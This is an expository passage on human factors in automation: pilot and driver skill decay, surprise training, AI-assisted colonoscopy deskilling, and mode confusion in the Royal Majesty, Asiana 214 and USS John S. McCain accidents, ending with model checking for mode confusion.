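No gaze rule can catch a driver who sees the hazard but expects the car to handle it. Victor and others tested this on a track in 2018, with 76 drivers supervising a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then approached an obstacle that it would not avoid, and 21 of the drivers hit it while looking at it. Their instructions had explained the system's limits, so ignorance of those limits is an unlikely explanation for the crashes.

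The evidence therefore supports using stricter camera monitoring to keep drivers from looking away, as happened at San Antonio, but not to prove that they are ready to take over. Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Fuchs and others (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the system, which then held the center of the lane less precisely. The small errors remind the driver that the car needs help. This works only with hands on the wheel, so a carmaker would have to give up the hands-free driving it sells.

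## Whether the person can still do the task by hand

A person who is alert when control arrives may still be out of practice. Pilots need practice to maintain at least three separate abilities. The first is hand skill, which means reading the instruments and moving the controls accurately. The second is keeping track of where the aircraft is, what should happen next and whether the instruments make sense. The third is knowing the procedures for rare events, such as stalls, that most pilots meet only in a simulator. In tests of airline pilots, hand skill has held up better than the ability to keep track, although public concern is mostly about hand skill.

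### Hand skill and keeping track

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures and at other mental parts of the job. Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year.

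Each pilot flew a simulator with a copilot who carried out instructions but gave no advice. The pilots flew on autopilot, then by hand with the flight director's guidance, and then by hand without it. They also navigated by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments and made three instrument systems fail, one at a time.

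| Task | Pilots who practiced it at least sometimes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand with the flight director | 11 of 16 | More than 300 feet off in 5 of 48 altitude assignments on arrival |
| Flying by hand without it | 2 of 16 | The same, 5 of 48 |
| Navigating by radio beacon | None | 15 of 16 pilots made at least one significant error |
| Recognizing puzzling instrument readings | 7 of 16 | 15 of 16 came close to a stall when the airspeed readings were wrong |

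Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots, who missed 1 of 48 altitude assignments on autopilot. The difference from hand flying was not statistically significant, though a sample that small could easily miss a real decline. The researchers described the pilots' hand skills as rusty but largely intact.

The navigation errors were more serious. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all of them tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they had stopped checking where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot flying without the automation has to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it".

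The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447, except that here every display showed the same wrong speed. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the fault. But 15 also followed the false reading until the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which the pilot flying Air France 447 failed to do, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

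These results are a better fit for Bainbridge's prediction that unused knowledge fades than for her prediction about fine control. Casner and colleagues had no earlier results from the same tests for these pilots, so they infer the decline from the pilots' reports of thorough early training and little recent practice. About every two minutes, they also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that these pilots habitually let the automation fly without following along, and so lost the ability to do its work. But mind-wandering during the test could also have caused the errors without any long-term loss of skill.

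Casner and colleagues' reassuring result about hand-flying skill applies to pilots who had first learned to fly thoroughly without automation. The researchers warn that it may not hold if airlines reduce that early training.

### Procedures that pilots know but do not use

Pilots regularly rehearse some emergencies, but they usually know what is coming. The news release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment on how well this training works when the emergency is unexpected. NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active 747 pilots on events they had trained for. The pilots took longer to respond when an event came unexpectedly, and they had trouble applying the procedures they had learned.

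Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that this earlier experiment did not check how surprised the pilots were. They distinguish surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, from startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening. They put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice, once with notice and once without. Half the pilots had the unexpected stall first.

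All the pilots had just been briefed on the standard recovery and had practiced it in the simulator. Before the unexpected stall, the researchers told them that a new part of the session, about disorientation, had begun. They then asked each pilot to look down at a scale and rate how sick he felt. While he was looking away, a simulated tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds.

| Recovery step | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
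|---|---|---|
| Switched off automatic thrust first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots completed fewer of the recovery steps when the stall was unexpected than when it was announced, and none completed more. Forgetting cannot explain this, since the pilots had practiced the recovery minutes earlier. They knew the procedure but had to realize that it applied. This problem is separate from skill decay, and more practice of the same announced exercise might not solve it.

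The second row of the table makes the pilots look worse than they were, because a pilot who lowered the nose but moved the ailerons sharply at about the same time got no credit for lowering it. All 20 recovered safely, losing an average of 1,693 feet in the unexpected stall and 1,508 feet in the expected one. Part of the difference must also come from looking away, which the researchers acknowledge probably affected measures such as response time. The pilots reported far more surprise in the unexpected stall but not significantly more anxiety, so fear in a real emergency could make their performance worse.

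### Training for surprise

Researchers at the same Dutch institutes next tested whether less predictable training would help. They split 20 airline pilots into two equal groups, and both practiced engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. One group knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. The other knew only that something would go wrong, and its failures came in mixed order, with different timing and wind.

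Both groups then faced a partial engine failure followed by a weakened rudder, a combination they had not practiced. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight. The difference is large for such small groups, and the two groups had similar basic handling skills. But the unpredictable training did not help with a false airspeed reading, which neither group had practiced. It evidently taught pilots to apply what they had learned about uneven thrust in a new situation, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

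Another approach is to give pilots a routine for the first moments after a surprise. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 pilots a procedure called COOL:

1. Calm down: breathe deeply and relax the shoulders and hands.
2. Observe: read out the basic instruments before analyzing the problem.
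3. Outline: say what the problem seems to be.
4. Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

A control group of 12 practiced the same failures without the procedure. In the tests that followed, pilots using COOL made better decisions, meeting 60 percent of the researchers' criteria on average, compared with 34 percent for the control group. They were no better at diagnosing the problem and were worse at the immediate flying, where they met 55 percent of the criteria and the control group met 78 percent.

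In one test, a piece of cargo appeared to slide towards the tail and pitched the nose up violently. Ten of the COOL pilots let the nose rise too far. Of the eight whose recordings were available, five started reading out instruments before they had brought the nose back down, although the instructions had told them to fly the aircraft first. The researchers suggest adding "fly" as an explicit first step and simplifying the procedure. Without such changes, COOL is better suited to failures that leave time to think than to those that need an immediate response.

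### The colonoscopy study

A different kind of evidence comes from medical experts doing their ordinary work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before its introduction with those done on days without it in the three months after.

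The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients when working without it afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient hardly changed.

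This was an observational study, and its main comparison, between patients seen before and after the software was introduced, was not randomized, although the date determined by chance which of the later patients had the software. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex. That adjustment cannot remove every other difference between the periods, and the study had no comparison clinics that never introduced the software.

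Workload may be one such difference. The researchers counted 795 eligible colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterward, with or without AI, even though the later count excluded the first 100 at each clinic. If the doctors were busier, the workload rather than AI may have made them search less carefully.

Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practicing for an average of 27.6 years, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. They may instead have become less vigilant because they got used to waiting for a marker. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves told GI & Hepatology News that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call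 the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practice less of what the tool does reliably and give more attention to other tasks. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

For a patient examined without the software, a missed adenoma is equally harmful whether the doctor has lost skill or attention. But the remedy depends on which was lost, since a reminder to search carefully might quickly restore attention but would not restore skill.

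The possible drop also makes the software's benefit harder to estimate. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In a reply to the letters, they suggest that doctors in the trials' comparison groups may also have become worse at working without AI. In the worst case, a decline of the full 6 points, the gain over those doctors' original performance would be only about 2 points. The researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

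### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The oldest rules limit how long a pilot can go without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can fly alone in good visibility after almost two years away, but flying on instruments requires experience within the past six months. The shorter limit fits the evidence that mental skills fade faster. But an airline pilot who flies 600 hours a year, mostly on autopilot, can meet these limits while rarely practicing the work the automation does.

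Regular hand flying addresses this more directly. The FAA has encouraged it, but *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft* (Petitt, 2018) argues that pilots have few opportunities to do it and may get fewer. Casner and colleagues recommend some practice without the flight director, because following its guidance probably does too little to maintain instrument-reading skills. Their data provide little support for a particular amount of practice. Pilots who reported more recent hand flying did not do significantly better on arrival or approach, but the researchers did not assign anyone extra practice, so they could not properly test its effect.

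Hand flying with the map and the flight computer on also leaves out much of the mental work. Casner and colleagues therefore suggest practicing navigation and fault diagnosis as well, possibly on a desktop simulator. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation's work more actively, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. Pilots who reported practicing fault diagnosis in their regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed, so this practice may need to be more varied.

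Upset training teaches pilots to recover from stalls and extreme attitudes. In 2015, the FAA and its European counterpart recommended including surprise and startle in it. The Dutch experiments found measurable benefits from unpredictable exercises and mixed results for a startle procedure, but they tested pilots immediately after training. A real emergency may come months or years later, or at an altitude where the pilots have never practiced flying by hand, as on Air France 447. The experiments do not show how much of the benefit would remain in either case.

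Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled practice for doctors with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Nobody has yet shown that this prevents a decline in skill, but clinics could test it by randomly assigning doctors to different amounts of unaided practice and comparing their detection rates several months later.

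## Not knowing what the automation is doing: Royal Majesty, Asiana 214 and USS John S. McCain

A well-practiced operator can still fail to take over because they are wrong about what the automation is doing. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995, the officers did not realize for about 33 hours that the autopilot was steering by an estimated position. The pilots of Asiana 214 in 2013 were wrong about their automatic thrust control for little more than a minute, but they were landing at the time. On the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017, the crew did not know which console controlled the steering.

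### Modes that change by themselves

A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to commands and what it does without them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner whose pilots use the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. An entry of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same there as one of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who is wrong about the mode could descend about four times as fast as intended.

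Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another, and so mispredicts what it will do. Much of the early research concerned simple devices such as word processors, which acted only when the user did something. Cockpit automation can also change mode without a command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. The switch to alternate law on Air France 447 was one such change. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots can now make a mode error by doing nothing, because the automation may fly for a long time in a mode nobody meant to select.

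One command can also have different effects at different moments. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India. Its pilots could activate open descent mode by entering a lower altitude and pulling a knob, but if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, entering the lower altitude was enough. In this mode the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The pilot apparently did not know how close he was to the old target, so he had no reason to expect the mode change. The crew discovered it 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

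Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated flight with many events that required them to understand the automation's modes. During an aborted takeoff, 13 of the 20 did not realize that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he was following the procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Later, the pilots had to leave an automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision, and 14 thought at least one unsuitable method would work.

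The researchers chose these events to expose gaps in knowledge, so the results do not show how often pilots get confused on ordinary flights. A few pilots who left the autothrottle on could correctly describe its mode afterwards, so they had the right knowledge but failed to use it.

### Royal Majesty: 17 miles off course

The Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the GPS antenna cable, which began to separate from its connector about 52 minutes into the trip. The receiver briefly regained the satellite signal, then lost it for good at 1:12 p.m. and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from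 the last known one and the ship's speed and heading.

The receiver had four ways to signal this change, and all of them failed to alert the officers:

- It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second. It was in the chart room, behind the main console, where the officer on watch probably could not hear it.
- It displayed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning, in small letters on a screen about 3 inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant. They testified that they never saw them on this trip, although they read positions off the same screen every hour.
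- It marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to check this mark. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing.
- It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm. The installer had not connected one.

The main console therefore looked just as it had before, with a map that showed the ship on its track.

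The officers had some reason to think that a GPS failure would be obvious. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 meters. Earlier GPS faults had usually set off this alarm and made the map jump around. This time both devices were calculating the position from the same speed and heading instruments. If $x_0$ is the last satellite position, $v$ the velocity according to those instruments and $d$ the drift that the calculations left out, then

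$$x_{\text{GPS}} \approx x_{\text{autopilot}} \approx x_0 + \int v\,dt, \qquad x_{\text{true}} = x_0 + \int (v + d)\,dt$$

The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's, and the difference stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted. The true error was the accumulated drift, $\int d\,dt$, which reached 17 nautical miles after about 33 hours, an average of half a knot. The weather could plausibly account for this. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, and the wind also pushed on the ship's tall sides.

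The officers' checks had the same weakness as the alarm. The captain required them to plot the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour, but they took each position from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with the map.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which found its position independently from radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. on June 10 and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to believe, because soon afterwards the ship passed a buoy some 15 miles from the one he was expecting. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers. The second officer said he used the Loran-C only as a backup in case the GPS failed, but that helps only if someone knows the GPS has failed.

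The autopilot could have made this comparison itself, but STN Atlas had designed it to use one receiver at a time. Near Bermuda the two receivers normally differed by up to a mile, so a comparison alarm would have needed a wide margin to avoid constant false alarms. Even with a margin of two miles, a steady drift of half a knot would have set off the alarm after about four hours.

On the evening of June 10, the crew had several more chances to find the error as the ship approached the coast.

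| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | The chief officer sees a radar target where he expects the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It is probably a different buoy, which marks a wreck |
| 7:20 p.m. | The ship passes the buoy. Glare from the setting sun keeps him from identifying it by eye |
| About 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights, which are on Nantucket Island. The second officer, now on watch, does nothing |
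| 9:45 p.m. | The master asks whether the second officer has seen the next buoy. He says yes, although he has not |
| Soon after 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead. The second officer again does nothing |
| 10:20 p.m. | The ship veers unexpectedly, and he switches to manual steering |
| 10:25 p.m. | The ship runs aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket |

Finding a buoy at the expected time and place was probably a coincidence, but it seemed to confirm that the GPS was right. The second officer had less excuse, because he didn't see the buoy he was expecting and told the master he had. He explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. A depth alarm might have alerted him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it on its harbor setting of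 zero.

Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB wrote that the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours. That figure matches the time since the ship left the pier, but the autopilot had been steering by dead reckoning for about an hour less.

The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly to use it, defects in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. STN Atlas's navigation manual had already warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly, and suggested that the next stage of development should automate the supervision too.

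### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that did not control speed

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good weather. According to UPI's *NTSB: Autopilot, autothrottle off at time of Asiana 214 crash* (2013), the pilot flying had more than 9,000 flight hours but only 43 on this type of aircraft. Air traffic control had asked the crew to keep the speed at 180 knots until 5 nautical miles from the runway. By that point the aircraft was well above the normal descent path. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* and AIN's *Asiana 214* describe how the attempt to get back down to it went wrong:

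1. The pilot set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in the autopilot, ready for a climb if the crew had to abandon the landing.
2. To descend faster, he selected flight level change mode, which takes the aircraft to the target altitude. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so it started to climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle.
4. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.
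5. He lowered the nose and descended more steeply. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

UPI puts the change at about 1,600 feet. The aircraft then slowed quickly, and at 500 feet it was at the correct approach speed of 137 knots and only slightly above the proper path. Both readings would have been reassuring, but the thrust was still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 it needed. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing at this point.

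The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It hit a seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died. The crew had gone roughly 70 seconds without noticing that nothing was controlling their speed, based on a descent from 1,600 to 200 feet at 1,200 feet per minute.

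NTSB investigator Bramble told the Flight Safety Foundation that the climb surprised the pilot, who had apparently forgotten setting 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier. Bramble said the pilot then believed the autothrottle would go back to controlling speed after he had moved the levers by hand. The pilot also counted on a 777 feature that automatically switches on the autothrottle to keep the aircraft above a safe minimum speed, but that feature does not work in HOLD.

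The crew also came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and controlled the speed again. The other captain switched off the flying pilot's flight director but left his own on.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's errors: they managed the descent badly, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly and were slow to abandon the landing. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which it said Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. It also cited fatigue and poor supervision by the instructor pilot.

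Asiana put more of the blame on the aircraft's design. KQED reports that the airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor their speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough. The airline said that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed even after a pilot put it in HOLD, and that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Asiana also complained that the low-speed alert came too late for the crew to recover so close to landing, according to AIN (2014).

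The NTSB was right to treat the crew's monitoring as central, because any of the three pilots could have caught the error by watching the airspeed, without knowing anything about HOLD. But a pilot who thinks the automation is protecting the airspeed has less reason to watch it. An undocumented gap in that protection is therefore worse than no protection for a pilot who would otherwise have watched closely.

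A clearer display alone might not have corrected the pilot's false belief. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, distinguishes between misidentifying the current mode and misunderstanding how it behaves, and the Asiana pilot did both. Even if a larger indicator had made him notice the word HOLD, he might still have expected the automatic protection to work. He needed either better training or an autothrottle that behaved as he expected.

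### USS John S. McCain: steering at the wrong console

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in a busy shipping lane in the Singapore Strait. The crew were moving thrust control from the helm to a second console, the lee helm. According to the NTSB's findings, as listed by PassageMaker, a sailor unintentionally moved steering control there as well. The helmsman's controls stopped working, so he thought the ship could no longer steer. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) calls this a "perceived loss of steering".

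The steering worked throughout, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, but the crew had lost track of where to control it. Their next actions helped turn the ship into the tanker's path. The port and starboard throttles were not linked and ended up at different settings, which makes a ship turn towards the side with less thrust. Sailors at the after steering station, a backup position, then briefly turned the rudder to port.

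The ships collided at 5:24 a.m. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports 10 killed and 48 injured. Some sailors on the bridge did not know a collision was imminent until it happened, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*.

The crew were using the steering system in its backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident. The NTSB listed the use of this mode as a contributing factor and, as quoted by ISHN, said it allowed an "unintentional, unilateral transfer".

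The NTSB, however, blamed the Navy's oversight more than the design. Its main conclusion, quoted in Professional Mariner, was that a "lack of effective operational oversight of the destroyer by the U.S. Navy" led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The bridge team also failed to follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering, which required them to warn nearby ships.

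The Navy reached similar conclusions. A cover memo to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* calls the collision avoidable, and the Naval Safety Command lists failures by the ship's leaders and the sailors on watch. The problems it names include the decision to move thrust control in congested water and the procedures for transferring steering and thrust. The NTSB places more of the responsibility on the Navy's oversight of the ship and says more about the missing safeguard.

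The safeguard could have prevented the accidental transfer even with a poorly trained crew. Training could have helped the crew work out which station had the steering after the transfer, or taught them not to rearrange the controls with other ships so close.

### Where each case fits the idea of an envelope

| | Royal Majesty | Asiana 214 | USS John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the change | A loose antenna cable | The pilot moving the thrust levers to idle | A sailor moving control of the thrust |
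| What the crew could see | "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room | HOLD as the autothrottle mode | A helm that no longer steered the ship |
| What the crew believed | The GPS was working and the ship was on its track | The autothrottle would keep the speed up | The ship had lost its steering |
| How long the error lasted | About 33 hours | About 70 seconds | A few minutes |
| What could have exposed it | The Loran-C position or the missing buoy | The airspeed or the idle thrust levers | A check of which console had the steering |

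The Royal Majesty's autopilot left its operating envelope in the ordinary sense, because it needed satellite positions to hold the ship on its track and carried on without them. The receiver detected the exit almost at once, but no effective alert reached anyone, so for the ship as a whole the exit was unannounced.

The pilots of Asiana 214 did not recognize a mode change that occurred inside the automation's operating envelope. The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, but once it was in HOLD, the pilots had to control the speed themselves.

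The McCain hardly fits the idea of an envelope, because sailors were steering the ship by hand and control passed between people at different consoles. Neither the helmsman nor the sailor at the lee helm knew that the steering had moved from the helm to the lee helm. A handover between two people can therefore fail in the same way as one between a machine and a person, if nobody tells them that it has happened.

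### What could prevent mode confusion

Sarter and Woods's simplest proposal is to build systems with fewer modes, though they recognize that customers may want many options. They also suggest showing a history of what the automation has done and signaling mode changes by sound or touch, because operators' eyes are often busy. They recommend that training include practice with the modes in realistic situations, since the pilots in their experiment could know a fact and still fail to use it.

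They are more doubtful about having the machine block commands that look like mistakes, because that would require knowing what the operator intended. On Asiana 214, selecting flight level change with 3,000 feet as the target made no sense for a pilot who wanted to descend, but it could have been reasonable for one who wanted to abandon the landing and climb.

Sarter and Woods also discuss requiring every member of the team to agree to each command before it takes effect, but they think this would create too much work if it applied to every command. It seems much more practical for transfers of control, which are less frequent than steering commands. On the McCain, if the lee helm had been required to accept the steering before the helm lost it, both sailors would have known where it was going.

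For ships like the Royal Majesty, the NTSB recommended alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them, and autopilots that compare independent position receivers. These measures address what went wrong more directly than telling crews to watch the screen more carefully. But they would not have made the second officer act on the lookouts' reports, so the NTSB also asked for better training and watchkeeping.

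The NTSB's report on the Royal Majesty cites a study of 100 marine accidents that supports working on both crews' knowledge of their equipment and the equipment's design. Inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 of the accidents, and poor design for human users contributed to a third. The most common problem was that crews misused radar or didn't use it, so the study covers much more than mode confusion.

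The NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask what happens to the whole system when each part fails, would probably have revealed the Royal Majesty's fault before the ship sailed. The method is less suited to Asiana 214, because no part failed. To find the gap in the speed protection, engineers would have had to examine how the automation's modes interact, which formal methods can do systematically.

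## Checking a design for mode confusion before it is built

Some mode confusion follows from the way a system's modes fit together, so engineers can look for it before they build anything. They describe the machine and the operator's beliefs separately, then search for a sequence of events after which the two disagree. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, demonstrated the method on an airliner's autopilot:

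1. Write the automation as a state machine, which is a list of its modes with a rule for which mode follows each event. Events include button presses and changes in the situation, such as getting close to a chosen altitude.
2. Write the operator's mental model as a second, usually smaller, state machine.
3. Define what it means for the two to agree. For example, both might have to predict that the aircraft will stop climbing at the chosen altitude.
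4. Start the two machines in agreement and feed them the same events.
5. Have a program called a model checker try the events in every order. If the two ever disagree, it prints the sequence that led there, known as a counterexample.
6. Change the design, the display or the training, and run the search again.

In symbols, suppose event $e$ takes the automation from state $m$ to $\delta(m,e)$ and the operator's belief from $h$ to $\eta(h,e)$. If $P(m)$ is what the automation will really do and $Q(h)$ is what the operator expects, the design passes when

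$$P(m) = Q(h) \quad \text{for every pair } (m,h) \text{ that some sequence of events can reach}$$

With a finite number of pairs, the search can cover them all. Simulator tests with real pilots are much more realistic than a search that uses a two-line description of a pilot, but they can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby therefore recommends model checking in addition to simulator tests.

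### A four-state autothrottle

This simplified example was suggested by the Asiana 214 accident. A real airliner's autothrottle has more modes, and its behavior also depends on other systems. The autothrottle here has four states and responds to four pilot actions. The last four columns of the table show the state that follows each action.

| State | Protects speed? | Speed button | Level change button | Levers moved by hand | Off switch |
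|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | No | SPEED | LEVEL CHANGE | OFF | OFF |
| SPEED | Yes | SPEED | LEVEL CHANGE | SPEED | OFF |
| LEVEL CHANGE | Yes | SPEED | LEVEL CHANGE | HOLD | OFF |
| HOLD | No | SPEED | LEVEL CHANGE | HOLD | OFF |

The pilot's model has only two states, on and off. Either button turns the autothrottle on, the off switch turns it off, and moving the levers changes nothing. The pilot believes the autothrottle protects the speed whenever it is on.

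Starting from OFF, no single action makes the pilot wrong. Two actions are enough:

| Action | Autothrottle | Pilot's belief | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | OFF, no protection | Off, no protection | Yes |
| Press the level change button | LEVEL CHANGE, protected | On, protected | Yes |
| Move the levers | HOLD, no protection | On, protected | No |

Pressing either mode button afterwards makes the two agree again. A pilot could therefore pass through HOLD on many flights without getting slow enough to need the protection, and never learn that it was missing.

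One fix is to make HOLD protect the speed as well. The pilot's two-state model is then correct after every sequence, and the design passes. The other fix is to leave the autothrottle unchanged and give the pilot a better model, but then the designer has to work out how much the display must show.

### The altitude that the autopilot did not capture

Rushby took his example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew, level at 2,100 feet, received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen altitude. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a leveling-off mode called ALT CAP. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The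 aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

Capture had in fact armed, but the autopilot disarmed it on entering ALT CAP. When the captain adjusted the vertical speed, the autopilot left ALT CAP for an ordinary climb mode, and nothing was left to end the climb. The only sign of this vulnerability was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the display.

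Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, one for its four pitch modes (which control how it climbs or holds altitude) and one for whether capture was armed. He described the pilot with a single belief, that once capture is armed it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The pilot's belief matches the autopilot's state if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off whenever capture is armed or the autopilot is in ALT CAP, and only then. The model checker, Murφ, took 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time to find the captain's error, in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed.

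Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the same problem by manually examining a formal description. They proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot begins to hold the altitude. Rushby translated this repair into his own model, checked it, and then had to make two more changes.

| Design | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Original | After the captain's sequence, the pilot expects the aircraft to level off and it does not |
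| Capture stays armed through ALT CAP, and altitude hold disarms it | If the pilot selects altitude hold during the climb, capture disarms, but the pilot thinks it is still armed |
| Altitude hold suspends capture without disarming it | If the pilot presses the capture button again in ALT CAP, the pilot thinks capture is off, but the aircraft still levels off |
| The autopilot also ignores the capture button in ALT CAP | No disagreement in any of the 7 reachable states |

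The first repair fixed the known problem but introduced another, which the manual review had not reported. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their change might conflict with other goals of the autopilot, so the recheck supports both their caution and Rushby's method.

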